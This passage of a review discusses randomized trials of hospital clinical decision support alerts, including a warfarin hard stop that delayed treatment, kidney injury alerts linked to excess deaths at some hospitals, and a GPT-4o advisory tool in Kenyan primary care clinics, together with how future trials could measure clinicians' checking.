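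Developers could test that assumption by measuring how often the intended users keep a right answer when the software is wrong. They would need roughly 350 such decisions to estimate a rate of about 65% to within five percentage points. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in Chanda's study were of this kind, so an experiment that relied on natural errors would need about 5,400 decisions in all. Planting errors would make the experiment much smaller, but the planted errors would have to be as hard to recognise as the software's own.

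## Trials in working hospitals: when a stronger alert does harm

A hospital whose clinicians override most alerts can make the important ones harder to override. In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with the alert for prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the combination in the invented example of the woman with a urinary infection. Their nearly hard stop changed prescribing far more than an ordinary alert did, but the trial ended early because four patients had to wait for drugs they needed.

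### A phone call before the drug

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the stop or to usual practice. About 95% were residents and the rest were nurse practitioners. In usual practice, pharmacists telephoned the prescriber when they saw that a patient had orders for both drugs. With the stop, a window told the prescriber that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, prescribers could get around the stop by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems, or by telephoning a pharmacist.

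The researchers counted a response as desired if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the stop and in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the comparison group. But in the group with the stop, two patients received the antibiotic late and two received warfarin late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The trial ended after six of its planned seven months.

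In both groups, the decision could depend on a phone call between a prescriber and a pharmacist. In usual practice the pharmacist had to call, and the patient received both drugs if the pharmacist forgot. The stop made the prescriber responsible for calling instead, so a forgotten call left the patient without one of the drugs. Strom thought the prescribers had probably got distracted partway through the order and never called.

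Other staff could not easily make up for a forgotten call because a blocked order, like the misrouted orders in incident reports, presumably never reached the pharmacist or the nurse.

The quick exemption also applied only when the antibiotic was prescribed for prevention. A patient who already had Pneumocystis pneumonia needed the drug more urgently, but the prescriber still had to telephone. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital wrote in an accompanying editorial that this antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections, and that the delay put these patients at greater risk than the interaction did. Physicians could usually choose another antibiotic for a urinary infection, so the stop would have been right for the woman who had one.

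### When a cancelled order counts as a success

The main measure counted an alert as a success if the physician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This would include a physician who switched to a safer antibiotic, but also one who left to answer a page and forgot the order. The alert would have counted as a success even if the patient then waited three days for treatment.

The team found the delays because the hospital's ethics board had required it to monitor patients for harm. The board was worried about the comparison group, which would not get the stop. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, explains that the board at first rejected the trial because its members thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it would be unethical.

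The ten-minute limit may also have exaggerated the benefit. If a pharmacist telephoned after 15 minutes and persuaded the prescriber to cancel the warfarin, the cancellation probably did not count as a success for the comparison group.

It is unclear whether the stop did more harm than good. Four delays in 194 alerts is a rate of 2.1%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5%. The stop raised the share of desired responses by 43.7 percentage points, so there was one delay for about every 21 additional orders that prescribers dropped. Let *b* be the chance that avoiding the combination prevents a serious bleed, and *h* the chance that a delay causes equally serious harm. The stop does more good than harm only if

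0.437 × *b* > 0.021 × *h*.

If one delay in ten caused serious harm, the stop would have to prevent at least one serious bleed for about every 210 combinations avoided. The trial did not measure how often avoiding the combination prevented a serious bleed (*b*) or how often a delay caused serious harm (*h*). The interaction is dangerous enough that the stop may well have prevented more harm than it caused, but the delays would still be unacceptable if the hospitals could avoid them.

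Public accounts differ on whether the delays injured anyone. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed, but Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the stop "actually hurt people," as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. The published abstract calls the delays clinically important but does not describe any injuries.

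The hospitals went back to having pharmacists call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons. Strom recommended reserving hard stops for orders with no legitimate exception, such as isotretinoin for a pregnant woman. For other orders, the software could send the blocked request to a pharmacist, who would call the prescriber. Someone would still have to act on the request, but a forgotten order would remain on a list.

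### A weaker alert at the same hospitals

The Pennsylvania group also tested a milder way to get prescribers' attention. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied alerts about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also increase the risk of bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to a standard passive alert or to one that required a response. According to Veeva's trial listing, *Warfarin and Non Steroidal Anti Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, prescribers had to pause and enter a reason for overriding the customized alert.

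| Drug ordered with warfarin | What the stronger alert required | Desired response | Desired response in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller | Enter a reason | 25% | 28%, with a passive alert |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Call a pharmacist or state the exempt use | 57.2% | 13.5%, with pharmacists calling prescribers |

Having to give a reason made no clear difference. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22% higher with the stronger alert, but the result is compatible with anything from a 31% reduction in the odds to slightly more than a doubling.

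The two trials began a week apart at the same hospitals, so the prescribers were largely the same people. But the drugs and the comparison groups differed, and prescribers may have had better reasons to continue with a painkiller than with the antibiotic. The most likely explanation for the difference is still how much effort each alert required. A prescriber can enter a reason, good or bad, in seconds. A phone call takes longer and involves a second person, so the prescriber has more reason to reconsider but may also abandon an order that the patient needs.

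### Kidney injury alerts in six hospitals

An alert can also do harm without blocking anything. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) studied 6,030 inpatients with acute kidney injury, a sudden decline in kidney function. The condition causes no symptoms at first, and staff often fail to record it. The researchers expected patients to do better if clinicians knew about it sooner.

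The record system randomly assigned each patient to an alert or to usual care. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared when anyone who could enter orders opened the chart. It had an option to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and a link to a set of tests, but no advice specific to the patient. Nurses and pharmacists did not receive it. For patients in usual care, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it.

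The alert changed clinicians' behaviour slightly. They ordered an intravenous fluid drip for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% without it, and recorded the kidney injury for 70% with the alert and 63% without it. The main outcome (worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days) occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

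Results differed greatly between hospitals, which the overall result does not show. Four of the six were teaching hospitals, and the two non-teaching hospitals had 765 of the patients.

| Deaths within 14 days | With alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

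In the non-teaching hospitals, about 26 more patients with alerts died than the usual-care rate would predict. In the teaching hospitals, about 28 fewer died, although that difference was not statistically significant. The two differences nearly cancel out, so the trial's safety board, whose analyses combined all the hospitals, did not notice the problem while the trial was running.

### What might explain the deaths

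Chance is a more plausible explanation than the *P* value of 0.003 suggests. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results. They could have grouped the hospitals in other ways, and they looked at several outcomes. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 6%. Two hospitals are also too few to show that teaching status explained the difference.

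Some of the evidence makes chance a less likely explanation. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients at the non-teaching hospitals had died, the same rate as in usual care during the trial, so the comparison group's death rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, which is still an increase. Wilson and colleagues also mention their earlier trial at another hospital, where 7.7% of patients with alerts died compared with 7.1% without, but that difference is too small to add much evidence.

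Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* that the team had no "clear culprit" for the deaths. Clinicians could plausibly have given too much fluid, which can build up in the lungs, but accounting for fluids, breathing rate and oxygen levels did not explain the deaths. Neither did accounting for drug exposure, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who received the alert or the number of other alerts. These analyses could easily have missed a real cause because there were only 92 deaths at the two hospitals.

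The pop-up may still have distracted clinicians, because hospital records do not show what they would have checked without it. The researchers also suggest that larger teaching hospitals may have more safeguards against harms such as an inappropriate drug dose. If so, the same unhelpful response to an alert would reach more patients in a hospital where fewer people review orders, because there would be fewer chances to catch it. However, the trial did not measure who reviewed what.

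The alert does not appear to have helped patients overall, and it may have harmed some. A hospital using a similar alert should check its own death rates, although the evidence is too weak to conclude that alerts are dangerous in non-teaching hospitals.

### Alerts that recommend a specific action

The Yale team next tested alerts that told clinicians what to do. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) studied 5,060 patients with acute kidney injury at four hospitals. Each patient was taking at least one of three kinds of drug that might make the injury worse: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

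Within 24 hours, clinicians stopped at least one of the drugs for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% without it. The main outcome, the same as before, occurred in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% without it. This difference favours the alert but could be due to chance.

Among patients taking proton pump inhibitors, the outcome was clearly less frequent with the alert (27% compared with 31%). Any protection their kidneys gained from stopping the drug is unlikely to explain most of this difference. Clinicians stopped it for 22% of patients with the alert and 17% without, so the alert changed this decision for about five patients in 100. Stopping the drug would have had to prevent the outcome in four of those five to explain the whole difference, and the researchers' own analysis attributed only about 11% of the benefit to it. The alert may have improved care in other ways,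 or the subgroup result may be due to chance, as the deaths in the earlier trial could be.

More detailed help has not solved the problem. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024), a specialist team sent advice on individual patients through the record system at seven hospitals. Clinicians managed several aspects of kidney injury better, but patients did not do better on the main outcome, according to ConsultantLive's *Tailored EHR Alerts Fail to Improve AKI Management in Hospitalized Patients* (2024). *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same result from a trial of an alert and a bundle of recommended care among 2,208 patients in Nanjing.

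A 2026 trial at the University of Chicago went further and sent a kidney specialist to the bedside when a machine-learning score indicated a high risk of acute kidney injury. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* reports that these consults did not prevent a rise in the blood marker of kidney damage among 180 patients. A trial of that size could detect only a fairly large effect.

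The evidence is mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths but a lower risk that kidney injury would get worse. Accurate alerts can fail to help patients even when clinicians respond to them, partly because acute kidney injury has many causes and few proven treatments. These trials are therefore a weak guide to alerts about a known allergy or a tenfold overdose, for which the right response is usually obvious.

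### Generative AI in Kenyan clinics

The largest randomized test described here of generative AI advice with real patients took place at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. As an officer typed notes, the tool used the language model GPT-4o to review them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

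The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

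The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly among the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the comparison group's. If patients there were more likely to have a treatment failure for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw figures would make AI look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is better, but it does not establish that AI had a benefit.

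The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimate that a trial of rarer events, such as hospitalization or death, might need more than 100,000 patients.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, expert reviewers did find better records in the AI group, with about 70% greater odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may reflect the model's writing. Correct antibiotic use did not differ clearly between the groups. An earlier comparison of 39,849 visits in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with AI. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

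### How the clinical officers responded to red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues examined how clinicians responded to the advice, which is unusual for a trial with real patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

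The panel considered the officers' decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Only 195 officers followed it fully, so at least 521 of the unjustified decisions were to follow it only partly or not at all. Since most of the advice was good, underuse was probably a much bigger problem here than blind trust. The physicians in Chanda's experiment also rejected good advice, but they at least had to read it and record a final answer.

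This does not mean that the officers checked well. An officer who ignored a red signal may have considered the advice and disagreed, or may not have read it. The trial had only 42 cases of bad advice, so it could provide only a rough estimate of how often officers resisted it. The panel also could not find omission errors by reviewing red alerts. It would have had to look for missed problems among the visits with green signals and compare those visits with similar ones without AI.

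The design gave the officers some protection from automation bias, because the model commented on information they had already entered. But they used the tool every day, and some may have begun to write a rough first plan and wait for its colour rating. The trial enrolled patients for about three months and did not test the officers without AI afterwards. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that long-term reliance could erode skills.

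### Trials that changed who received the alert

Some recent studies sent the alert to someone other than the prescriber, or to several people at once. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomized project with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. The software displayed a warning in the record and automatically notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in standard care. They spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in standard care.

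In Philadelphia, a treatment could stall until the prescriber called the pharmacist, but here the software contacted the pharmacist directly and treatment started sooner. The project tested the warning and the notification together, so the pharmacist's separate contribution is unknown. The tasks also differed, since the Philadelphia alert was meant to prevent a drug order and this one was meant to speed up an order.

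*Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* (2025) tested roles more directly. Researchers randomly assigned notifications about blood thinners, mostly prompted by a dose that seemed wrong, to either the prescriber or a pharmacist. The analysis included 181 notifications to prescribers and 207 to pharmacists. When prescriptions changed, the median time to the change was two days in both groups. Pharmacists spent an average of 7.9 minutes on each notification, or about 27 hours for all 207. Few trials measure this workload, but a hospital needs to know it before moving alerts from one profession to another.

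The most striking result comes from a weaker design, a comparison of two periods. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, began sending high scores from Epic's deterioration model straight to the phones of rapid response teams, who treat patients who are getting worse. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% across 11 hospitals. Other changes in care or in the patients could explain part of the fall, and the hospitals also trained staff at the same time. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm" in NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. That is plausible, but the study could not compare the partnership with the algorithm alone.

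### Why trials rarely measure checking

Trials like Wilson's are cheap because the record system can enrol patients, assign them to groups and collect the results. The system records orders, test results and deaths, but not how carefully a pharmacist checked a dose, so measuring how often clinicians catch errors takes far more work.

Randomizing individual patients also makes a change in habits hard to detect. If alerts gradually make physicians less watchful, both groups of patients suffer because the same physicians treat them, and the comparison shows no difference. Assigning clinicians to groups, as Agweyu and Strom did, solves part of this problem. But the Philadelphia pharmacists still served prescribers from both groups, so that trial could not have shown a change in how carefully pharmacists checked.

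In Wilson's 2021 trial, clinicians saw alerts for about half of their patients with kidney injury, and the rest received usual care. If clinicians had come to depend on the alerts, the usual-care patients should have done worse than similar patients before the trial. Their death rates were broadly similar to those of the earlier patients, which is mildly reassuring. But death is a crude measure of whether someone noticed a kidney problem. The hospitals had also told clinicians about the trial, so they may have known that a missing alert did not rule out kidney injury.

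A trial to measure checking would assign the software to whole wards or hospitals, so that the physicians, pharmacists and nurses in each worked under the same conditions. It would also need to collect data before the software was introduced. Reviewers who did not know which wards had the software would examine a random sample of orders, including those with no alert, and record who caught each error and who missed it. These records would give the catch rates *p*, *n*, *p′* and *n′* needed for the formula for independent checks.

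A study to detect whether pharmacists catch fewer errors once they rely on the software would have to be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pharmacists catch 80% of the errors the software misses before they start to rely on it and 70% afterwards. Researchers would need about 290 such errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If 1% of orders contained one, reviewers would have to examine about 29,000 orders per group. At two minutes an order, this would take nearly 2,000 hours for both groups. The study would need still more orders because staff on the same ward tend to behave alike.

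Researchers could reduce this by concentrating on drugs that often cause errors, or by planting errors in the records of invented patients in a training version of the software. It would be unethical to let a planted error reach a real patient, but researchers could randomly switch off a low-risk reminder for short periods after clinicians had used it for a year, and compare those clinicians with others who had never had it. If the first group ordered fewer of the recommended tests while the reminder was off, that would be good evidence that they had come to rely on it.

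A trial of a hard stop would also have to follow every blocked order. Someone would have to judge, without knowing what happened next, whether the patient needed the drug, and then record how long the patient waited for it or a suitable substitute. The Philadelphia team had a record of every alert, so it could have made this wait a main outcome alongside the ten-minute measure.
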